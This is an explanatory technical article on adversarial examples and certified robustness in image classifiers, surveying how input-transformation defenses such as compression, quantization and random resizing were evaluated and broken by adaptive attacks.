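# Input-transformation defenses and certified robustness: which defenses against adversarial examples come with a proof

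## Adversarial examples and what a robustness guarantee states

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Most research uses images. A neural network takes an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Networks that classify ordinary photographs very accurately usually fail on photographs that an attacker has carefully altered, even when a person can't see the change.

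Many proposed defenses apply a transformation T to the input x before it reaches the classifier f, so the deployed system computes f(T(x)). The transformation might compress the image, add random variation or remove noise. The evidence for such a defense is usually that its designers attacked it and the attacks failed. A defense supported only by evidence of this kind is an *empirical defense*. Other methods supply a *certificate*, which is a proof that no change to a particular input within stated limits alters the prediction. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) count preprocessing among the empirical defenses and write that these cannot provide guarantees.

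### A panda and a gibbon

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction to change each value to increase the error. They then moved every pixel value in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

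Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum of n pixel values to explain why such a small change matters. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

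A network can cope with nearly all small changes and still fail on the ones an attacker would pick. Their experiments also show this difference between random and chosen changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an unprotected network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. Training it on images with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training it on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

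### The threat model

A claim of robustness needs limits on the attacker. Without them, the attacker could replace the picture of a panda with one of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the correct answer. The *threat model* is a statement of which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the defense's claims. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Getting any wrong answer is easier, so ruling it out is the stronger claim, and certificates usually address that claim.

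The usual way to limit the changes is to measure the distance between the original x and the altered version x′, and to cap it at some ε. Two ways of measuring dominate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length: square all the changes, add them up, take the square root. All inputs within distance ε of x form the *perturbation ball* around x. (Under ℓ∞ this "ball" is really a cube.)

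A robustness guarantee depends on the norm used to measure changes to the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, ten pixels by 80 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rules out the first two changes but allows every pixel value to change by 8 steps at once. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs with 3,072 values each, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Each limit therefore allows changes that the other forbids, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other at these sizes.

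Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits such as these two balls are a poor match for real threats, where someone might rotate a picture or rewrite a malicious program without breaking it. They defend using them by arguing that a system that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. But robustness inside a ball does not guarantee robustness to a rotated image outside it.

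The standard assumption about the attacker's knowledge is *white-box* access, which means the attacker knows the network, its weights and every detail of the defense. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. If the defense is randomized, the attacker knows the distribution from which it draws its random numbers, but not the draws it will make on the next input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adopts the same rule. The defense must make fresh draws each time. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defender adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

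### The guarantee as a formula

Write F for the whole deployed system, transformation included, and F(x) for the class it predicts. The system is robust at x, for a given norm and a given ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The guarantee applies to every image within the limit, and there are far too many to test one at a time. For a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can go up or down by as many as 8 steps. That makes 17 possibilities per value and up to 17^3072 different images, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Testing a large random sample doesn't establish much either, because it can easily miss rare failures and an attacker does not sample at random. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

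The guarantee is easier to compute with when restated in terms of the *margin*, which is the score of the originally predicted class minus the highest score among the other classes. The prediction is unchanged while the margin is positive, so the guarantee holds if the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is greater than zero. This replaces a vast number of checks with one minimization problem. However, Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a systematic review of certification methods, note that solving this problem exactly for the common type of network is NP-complete, which means that every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

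Bounding the smallest margin in the ball takes less computation than finding it exactly. The margin at any single x′ in the ball is an upper bound, so if an attack finds an x′ with a negative margin, the guarantee is false. Many certification methods instead compute a provable lower bound, and if that bound is positive, the guarantee is true. If the attack finds no such x′ and the lower bound is not positive, the question stays open for that input.

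### Searching for a counterexample

The standard search is *projected gradient descent*. It starts at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step that increases the error. If the step leaves the ball, the algorithm moves the point back to the nearest allowed image. It repeats this many times, often from several random starts, and succeeds if the prediction changes at any step.

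Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the best argument for trusting this search. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at many different places in the ball, but with very similar error values and no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better. This is decent evidence but not proof, and they acknowledge that their exploration does not exclude isolated points with much larger error.

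In practice, the search sometimes misses adversarial examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for one type of trained network on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit. The network's accuracy was 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a standard set of several complementary attacks. So for at least 8% of the images, an adversarial example existed that the first search failed to find, and AutoAttack may have missed others.

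Some defenses interfere with the search for adversarial examples. If a transformation has no useful gradient, a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow, and it fails whether or not the ball contains adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist on *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. They consider tests with off-the-shelf attacks to be of very limited use.

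One counterexample refutes a claim of robustness at an input, but a failed attack does not prove the claim, because it leaves almost the whole ball unexamined. Athalye and colleagues point out in their evaluation of ICLR 2018 defenses that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while the defender must show that none exists. A careful adaptive attack that fails is a reason to take a defense seriously, but it does not certify the defense.

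### Two accuracies around an unknown one

The same asymmetry carries over from single images to whole test sets. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a given attack. *Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share that the system classifies correctly and for which it also has a certificate covering the ball of radius r. Between them lies the number one would like to have, the accuracy under the worst possible attack within the threat model. (Usage varies. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the name "robust accuracy" to this ideal number, and treats the result of an attack as an upper bound on it.)

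Suppose a system correctly classifies 85 of 100 test images when nobody interferes. Attacks succeed on 15 of those 85, so robust accuracy is 70%. A certification method proves robustness for 45 images, so certified accuracy is 45%. The true worst-case accuracy lies from 45% to 70%, because 45 images have a proof and the system is known to fail on 30. The remaining 25 are undecided. A better attack might lower the upper bound to 60%, and a tighter proof might raise the lower bound to 50%. Li and colleagues stress that failing to certify an image does not show that it is vulnerable, since the method may be too loose.

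The two figures form a bracket only if they refer to the same system, images, norm and ε. Papers sometimes report them for different radii, which makes the bracket invalid. Within one setting, the two figures cannot cross. If an attack breaks an image that has a deterministic certificate, there is an error in the proof or the code. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which rounding errors in computer arithmetic caused some exact verifiers to produce false assurances.

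The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends heavily on how the network was built and on ε. According to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, training on adversarial examples tends to give better accuracy, both on ordinary images and under attack, but leaves a network that is hard to certify, while training for certification often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the gap widened as ε grew. This was partly because the certificates were looser at larger ε. Attacks that missed the worst case may also have contributed, but one cannot tell from the gap alone how much each factor mattered.

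### How certain a certificate is, and of what

The *certified radius* of an input is the size of the ball that its certificate covers. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, define the certificate as the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes, or a lower bound on that distance. A small certified radius may mean that the prediction changes close to the input, or only that the proof gives a loose lower bound.

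Certificates also differ in how certain they are. A *deterministic* certificate holds outright if the mathematics and code are correct, while a *statistical* one holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. Randomized smoothing, which bases its predictions on many noisy copies of an input, gives statistical certificates. These depend on how often the network returns each class under noise. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that nobody knows how to compute those frequencies exactly for a deep network, so they are estimated by sampling.

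The claim covers every x′ in the ball, not just 99.9% of them, which would offer little protection against an attacker looking for the other 0.1%. The 99.9% refers to the certification procedure, which can be misled by its sampling. If an input is vulnerable, the procedure will wrongly certify it with a probability of at most 0.1%. Over the 100 test images above, that comes to at most 0.1 false certificates on average, so the lower end of the bracket hardly changes.

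Finally, a certificate shows that the prediction is constant across the ball, but not that it is correct. A classifier that labels every picture "panda" satisfies the robustness formula with an unlimited certified radius, yet it is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images whose predicted class matches the true label, which can be checked on a labeled test set but not in use. Suppose a system receives a picture that someone may have altered by up to ε, and certifies its prediction at radius ε. The unaltered original lies inside that ball, so it would have received the same prediction, and any alteration made no difference to the result. But if the original shows a panda that the system would have classified as a gibbon, the certified prediction is also "gibbon".

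## Compression, quantization and denoising: five image transformations tested in 2018

Transforming an image before classifying it takes little computation and works with networks that are already trained. Compression and smoothing discard fine detail, so a suitable transformation might also remove the attacker's small changes. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* and reported that the best of them stopped most attacks. In 2018, the year the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Athalye and colleagues attacked its strongest defense with full knowledge of the transformation and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

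### What the transformations do

*Cropping and rescaling* takes 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. This moves the attacker's changes to new positions and a new scale. *Bit-depth reduction* keeps 3 of the 8 bits in each pixel value, which leaves 8 brightness levels per color instead of 256. *JPEG compression*, here at quality 75 out of 100, represents the image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each.

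The other two transformations rebuild the image. *Total variance minimization* drops about half of the pixels at random, then computes an image that roughly matches the rest while keeping the total difference between neighboring pixels small. This removes small fluctuations, along with some real texture. *Quilting* reassembles the image from a database of one million 5×5-pixel patches cut from unaltered training photographs. At each position, it uses either the closest patch in the database or a random one of the ten closest.

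Guo and colleagues argue for quilting because its output contains only pixels the attacker never modified. That is true, but the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm selects. In total variance minimization, the pixels kept after random dropping still carry the attacker's changes.

### The reported protection

The network, a ResNet-50, classified 76% of unaltered images correctly. Guo and colleagues ran four standard attacks on it and measured the size of each change relative to the image's ℓ2 norm. Without a defense, three of the attacks succeeded on nearly every image, and the fourth, a single-step attack, succeeded on 80–90%. The network classified 40–60% of the adversarial images correctly with cropping, and 30–40% with total variance minimization or quilting.

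They then trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images, which they had made against the original network. Quilting now blocked 80–90% of the attacks, even when the change approached 8% of the image's length. In a harder test, they attacked the retrained networks themselves. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did poorly, and the three other defenses reached at most about 50% accuracy. When the changes averaged 6% of the image's length, cropping kept at least 41% accuracy under each of the four attacks, and total variance minimization and quilting each kept about 31%.

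For comparison, a network that others had trained on adversarial examples fell to 1.84% accuracy under one of these attacks. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors their defenses in one respect, because the attacker did not know part of each defense. The attacker never took the transformation into account in their experiments, so these were not white-box tests.

Guo and colleagues attribute the protection to two properties of their best defenses, total variance minimization and quilting. Both are hard to differentiate, so a gradient-based attack can't easily work through them. Both are also random, so the attacker needs one change that works for a whole distribution of transformed images. Guo and colleagues expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can compute gradients through it.

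Both properties make adversarial examples harder to find, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that neither guarantees that there are none.

### What a proof for f(T(x)) needs

A proof has to cover every image x′ in the perturbation ball around x. The classifier never receives x′ itself, only T(x′), so the natural proof has two parts:

1. a bound on where T sends the ball, meaning a set S that provably contains T(x′) for every x′ in the ball;
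2. a proof that f returns the same class everywhere in S.

If T is random, S has to cover every possible draw, or the proof has to concern the probability of each answer instead.

Guo and colleagues supply neither part. The first is easy for a fixed crop, because no value in the result can change by more than ε if the enlargement averages neighboring values. It is harder for quilting, because a tiny change can make a different patch the closest one, and the new patch may differ from the old one by far more than ε. For total variance minimization, they give no bound on how far the rebuilt image can move. The second part is missing for all five transformations, because they prove nothing about f, an ordinary ResNet-50.

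### Bit-depth reduction, worked through

Suppose T is a bit-depth reduction that drops the five lowest bits of each value, so that 0–31 becomes 0, 32–63 becomes 32, and so on up to 224. There are seven thresholds, 32 steps apart. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can move each value by up to 8 steps.

The attacker can't move a value of 48 across a threshold, so T maps it to 32 and erases any change. A value of 28 normally becomes 0, but the attacker can raise it to 32, and T then returns 32. The attacker can move the eight values on each side of each of the seven thresholds across it, which makes 7 × 16 = 112 of the 256 possible values, or 44%.

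A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values. If they are spread evenly over the range, the attacker can push about 66,000 of them across a threshold. Each of these moves by 32/255, four times the attacker's change. (Rounding to the nearest of eight equally spaced levels gives the same count and slightly larger jumps.) The attacker can move the transformed image by up to 32.2 in ℓ2 distance, compared with at most 12.2 for the original image.

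So the first part of the proof can be given here, although Guo and colleagues do not give it. The set S consists of all images in which each of those 66,000 values takes one of two levels and the other values stay fixed. The second part is the obstacle, because someone would have to prove that f returns one class on every image in S. There are about 2^66,000 of them, and many are further from T(x) than any image in the original ball is from x.

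### Where quantization does give a certificate

The same idea can work for handwritten digits. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies transformations that replace each pixel with the nearest value in a short list. On MNIST, two values, black and white, are enough for good accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels that start between about 0.2 and 0.8.

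If an image has no such pixels, T sends the entire ball to a single image, so S has one element and f is constant on it, no matter how fragile f is elsewhere. If ten pixels are within reach, S has at most 1,024 elements, and a computer can check them all. Chen and colleagues certify robustness on MNIST with this type of defense. There is therefore no theorem that every input transformation must fail. The defenses of Guo and colleagues lack a bound that someone can compute and that is tight enough to use.

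Photographs lack the gap between black and white that makes discretization work. Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Keeping the image recognizable requires many closely spaced pixel values, but then many pixels lie near a border between two values, where a small change moves them across. They also tried fitting the list of allowed values to the dataset, but this still did poorly against strong attacks on CIFAR-10. They conclude that discretization is unlikely to help on such data if the network behind it is not already robust. Their evidence is strong, but they do not prove that discretization cannot help.

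*Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) tries to restore the gap between color clusters by choosing the number of colors separately for each image. This complicates a proof, because the attacker's changes can now affect the list of colors as well as the pixels, and a bound on T would have to cover both.

### What a transformation adds to an existing certificate

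The situation is different if f already has a certificate. Suppose T has *Lipschitz constant* L, which means that it never stretches the distance between two images by more than a factor of L:

‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose also that f has certified radius r at the transformed image T(x). If the attacker moves x by less than r/L, then T(x) moves by less than r, and the prediction stays the same. The whole system therefore has certified radius r/L at x. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) proves this for a case where T is the first part of a neural network and the rest has a certificate.

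A blur can replace each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using positive weights that add up to 1 and treating everything beyond the edge as black. Blurring the difference between two images then means averaging shifted copies of that difference. Neither shifting nor averaging can increase its ℓ2 length, so L = 1. If f has certified radius 0.5 at the blurred image, the system has certified radius 0.5 at the original. That guarantee comes entirely from f. If f has no certificate, r is zero or unknown, and so is r/L.

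Rescaling the input doesn't by itself improve the certificate, even though it can bring L below 1. Halving all pixel values, for example, gives L = 1/2, and the formula then doubles the radius. But f now has to classify darker images that are only half as far apart, so its certified radius on them will tend to shrink accordingly. Zeng and colleagues point out more generally that multiplying the input by a constant is equivalent to changing L.

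For bit-depth reduction, the rule gives only a small radius. Changing a pixel value by one step, from 31 to 32, moves the output by 32 steps, so L = 32 on 8-bit images. A radius of 0.5 therefore shrinks to about 0.016, which covers a change of three steps to a single pixel value. If pixel values can be any real numbers, no finite L exists, because an arbitrarily small change can cross a threshold. The rule underestimates the radius for an image whose values all lie far from the thresholds, as the MNIST example shows, because L is the worst case over all pairs of images.

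A certified f is therefore still missing. One way to get one is to build a network whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, notes that they yield a certificate from a single run.

### Adversarial images that the transformation leaves alone

A transformation T fails if the ball around x contains an image x′ that f misclassifies and T leaves unchanged. Then f(T(x′)) = f(x′), so the defended system makes the same mistake as the undefended one. To avoid this failure, T has to alter every adversarial image in the ball. Athalye and colleagues used this argument against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model. They found adversarial images that the model could produce, which a perfect version of the defense would have returned unchanged.

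The argument depends on such an image existing within the attacker's limits, and for the bit-depth reduction above it usually does not. T leaves an image unchanged only if every value is a multiple of 32 no larger than 224. The attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps, but a value of 48 is 16 steps from the nearest such multiple. The attacker can still succeed, but has to find an x′ for which f misclassifies the *transformed* image.

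In practice, attackers look for changes that still work after the transformation, even if it alters the image. The defense tests in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) include adversarial images optimized to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur.

The effect of compression also depends on whether the attacker alters the image before or after it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) treats compression as moving an image onto a coarser grid of possible images. If the attacker alters the image first, compression may suppress the part of the change that caused the error. If the attacker alters it after compression, a smaller change is enough to cause an error, because compression has shrunk the region around the image in which the classifier is correct. Testing a defense only against attacks made before compression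 therefore doesn't show how well it protects a system that receives compressed files someone has tampered with.

### Attacking through the transformation

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each one on a dataset its designers had used and within the limits they had set, so a successful attack contradicted the original claim. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random test images and required the attack to produce a randomly chosen wrong class.

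Seven of the nine defenses relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which means they deprived gradient-based attacks of a useful gradient. They did this by including a step without a derivative, adding randomness, or passing the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses trained the network on adversarial examples, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below what their designers had claimed.

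An attack that relies on gradients has to get past steps such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. The chain rule gives the gradient of the error with respect to x by multiplying how the error changes with T(x) by how T(x) changes with x. When T rounds its input, the second factor is zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. The gradient is therefore zero away from the thresholds, and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in.

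*Backward pass differentiable approximation* replaces only the second factor. The attack uses the real transformation T to compute the prediction, but substitutes a smooth function g to compute the gradient. Since most of these transformations return an image similar to the input, the simplest choice is g(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. The attack then computes the gradient of f at the transformed image and uses it to change the original.

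This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack usually needs more steps. But the error can't create a false success, because the attacker checks the result on the real defense, and any image that changes that defense's prediction is an adversarial example. Substituting g in both places loses this advantage, and Athalye and colleagues found that it was far less effective or did not work at all. Chen and colleagues approximate rounding more closely, using a weighted average of the permitted levels in which the nearest level counts most.

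The original tests made a defense called *thermometer encoding* look much stronger than it was. The defense replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (roughly 8/255). Athalye and colleagues used the approximate gradient to reduce this to 0%. When the designers combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, they reported 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. The same training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

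Adversarial images made for a different network had already reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defense reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so a result like this suggests that the full-access attack is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues give several other signs, including single-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, and attacks that fail on some images even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

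The approximation alone defeated two of the five transformations tested by Guo and colleagues, bit-depth reduction and JPEG. Cropping and rescaling is differentiable, so averaging gradients over many random crops was enough to defeat it. Total variance minimization and quilting required both techniques. Against the strongest defense, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the chosen wrong class for 100% of the images. The changes amounted to 1% of the image's length, the smallest size Guo and colleagues had considered. They had reported more than 60% accuracy at that size, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure before breaking the defense.

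### If the attacker does not know the transformation

Athalye and colleagues mention, after corresponding with the designers, that the defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. This would matter if real attackers didn't know which transformation was in use, but it is a weaker claim than white-box robustness, and more recent evidence makes it look doubtful for this kind of defense.

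Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial images against one *purifier*, a transformation intended to remove an attacker's changes. They then tested the images on systems with other purifiers, without querying those systems or adapting the attack to them. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, the images fooled systems that used filters, JPEG or generative models 80.4% of the time on average. The systems all used the same classifier, so the attacker lacked only the transformation, but Guo and colleagues' results depended on keeping that transformation secret.

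### Learned compression in 2025

The best recent evidence in favor of compression comes from Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), who tried hard to break it. *Keep It Real* tests compression methods that use neural networks to encode an image and reconstruct it. Some of these methods are designed only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are also designed for *realism*, meaning that the reconstructions should look like natural photographs, and they generate plausible detail to replace what compression removed. For instance, if the exact texture of some leaves is lost, the method generates new leaf texture.

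They ran several white-box and adaptive attacks on ImageNet classifiers behind these methods. One attack used the true gradients, another used the identity approximation described above, and a third used a separate network trained to imitate the compression. Accuracy with JPEG fell to 5.2% at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. A learned method called Hyperprior seemed robust to the attack with true gradients, with 78.8% accuracy at 4/255, but only because those gradients were useless to the attacker. The attack using the imitation network reduced its accuracy to 1%.

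CRDR, a method with an adjustable level of realism, was more robust. Under the most effective attack at 4/255, ResNet-50 kept 34.5% accuracy with high realism and 16.3% with low realism. Räber and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients do not explain the difference. At this limit, attacks on CRDR worked better with the true gradients than with the imitation network, and accuracy dropped towards zero when they allowed larger changes, as expected if the attack is working.

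Most of these attacks took only 10 steps, however. In a separate test on 5,000 images, they ran the attack with true gradients for longer:

| Steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 7.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Nearly half of the apparent robustness at 4/255 disappeared with more computation, but the advantage of realism remained. Part of that advantage existed before any attack, because the high-realism system classified 62% of unaltered images correctly and the low-realism system only 46%. Even relative to those starting figures, the high-realism system kept about twice as much of its accuracy. Realism is a real obstacle for today's attacks, and Räber and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, that realistic reconstructions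 keep the input close to the photographs on which the classifier trained. The effect's usefulness to a defender is less clear, because accuracy fell for all 11 already robust classifiers when they placed CRDR in front of them.

Perfect realism would not guarantee robustness, although Räber and colleagues suggest it would be an ideal defense because it would return every input to the set of natural images and eliminate the attacker's changes. If the ball contains a perfectly natural-looking image that f misclassifies, a perfectly realistic method need not alter it. The reconstruction could also look realistic but show the wrong object.

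They also do not bound the reconstructions that CRDR can produce from a perturbation ball, or prove that the classifier assigns them all the same label. The 19.2% is therefore only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack.

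## Random resizing and larger sets of random transformations

Guo and colleagues attributed the success of their best image transformations partly to randomness. Other researchers based entire defenses on randomness, expecting that an attacker could not find one change to an image that would work under all of the thousands or millions of possible transformations.

### Resizing and padding at random

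*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds two random steps before an ordinary ImageNet network. The first enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330. The second places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame and fills the rest with zeros. Together they can turn one image into any of 12,528 different inputs. The network needs no retraining, and with the steps added it still correctly classified more than 97% of the images it had classified correctly before.

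They tested the defense against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know about the random steps. The second targeted one fixed combination of size and position, and the third looked for a change that worked on 21 fixed combinations at once. The table gives the accuracy of one defended network, Inception-v3, under three attacks. The first attack changes each pixel value by 10 brightness levels in a single step. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, take many steps and look for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 distance, that causes an error.

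| Attack | Defense unknown | 1 combination | 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The high figures for the last two attacks are weak evidence of robustness. An attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction stops just past the point where it flips, so almost any disturbance can flip it back. In a separate test, enlarging the image by one pixel in each direction restored accuracy to 97.8% against Carlini–Wagner. Those adversarial images were fragile, but the perturbation ball may contain others that are harder to disrupt.

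Under Carlini–Wagner, the defense's accuracy fell by about 34 percentage points when the attacker considered 21 combinations instead of one, as the last column shows. This should have been a warning, because 21 is less than 0.2% of the total. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who considered all 12,528 would be stronger, but called such an attack "computationally impossible". They combined the random steps with a network trained on adversarial examples and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 defense competition. The same kind of network without the random steps came 56th.

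### Expectation over transformation

An attacker doesn't have to work through the combinations one by one. *Expectation over transformation* looks for the change δ that causes the largest average error L over the random transformations t:

maximize E_t[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct class. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

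∇E_t[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ_j ∇L(f(t_j(x + δ)), y).

Each step of projected gradient descent then uses this estimate and draws new transformations for the next step. These new draws prevent δ from becoming tailored to a fixed list of transformations, the fault that Athalye and colleagues found in the attack on 21 combinations.

In their evaluation of ICLR 2018 defenses, they ran this attack on the resizing defense with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. Accuracy fell from the reported 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image in all 10 trials, and they still made the defense output the wrong class they had chosen in advance for every image.

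The belief behind the defense is wrong for two reasons. First, the attacker doesn't need a change that works for every draw, because one that works for 90% of draws fools the system 90% of the time. Second, the draws are not independent, because the same network classifies all 12,528 versions and the versions look much alike. A change that fools the network on a sample of them therefore tends to fool it on the rest.

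*Stochastic Security* (2020) makes a related point about what the attacker is up against. If T is random and the system averages the scores f(T(x)) over many draws, the result

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

is a fixed function of x with nothing random left in it. It either has an adversarial example in the ball or it doesn't, as with any other classifier. Testing the defense with only a few draws gives a noisy estimate of F, and an attack can seem to succeed or fail because of that noise.

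### A barrage of 25 transformations

One response was to add much more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak defenses into one called BaRT. BaRT has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, color changes and denoising. For each image, it picks several at random, applies them in a random order and randomizes the strength of each. Ten transformations can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways.

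Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with the attacks that had defeated its predecessors. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they combined expectation over transformation with the smooth substitute functions of backward pass differentiable approximation. They reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of earlier defenses. No one published a successful attack until three years later.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, traced much of this apparent strength to the attack's substitute functions. Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, and the attack took its gradients from these networks. Each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so a network could not reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much further. The attack also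 passes the gradient through several of these networks in a row, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole estimate.

The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The rebuilt defense classified 88.1% of unaltered images correctly. An attack in the original style reduced accuracy to 52.3%, and an attack that treated every transformation as leaving the image unchanged reduced it to 36.5%. A third attack used the true gradient wherever one existed and the imitation networks only for the remaining transformations, which reduced accuracy to 25.2%.

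They then tried to build the best possible defense of this kind. They used only transformations with usable gradients, so that a good attack would be possible, and automatically tuned the settings for accuracy under attack. The defense classified 89.0% of unaltered Imagenette images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.8% under the ordinary expectation-over-transformation attack and to 6.3% under their improved attack.

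The improvement came mostly from making the gradient estimates less noisy. Ordinary expectation over transformation computes the error for each draw and averages the errors. The new attack averages the network's scores over the draws, then maximizes the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one. It also gives more weight to gradients that travel through the network's shortcut connections, and it combines gradients from many earlier steps so that the random part cancels. The attack left 23% accuracy with only the last of these changes and 51% with only the other two.

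AutoAttack, which was designed for non-random defenses, left this same defense with 85.5% accuracy. A designer who relied on it would have concluded that the defense was nearly perfect. The improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off, which made it hard to train the network against it. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the network against a shortened version, but accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7%. A non-random network with standard adversarial training kept 37.1%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, but the random defense trained this way still did worse than the non-random network, with 41.3% against 45.3%.

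### Attacks that ignore the randomness

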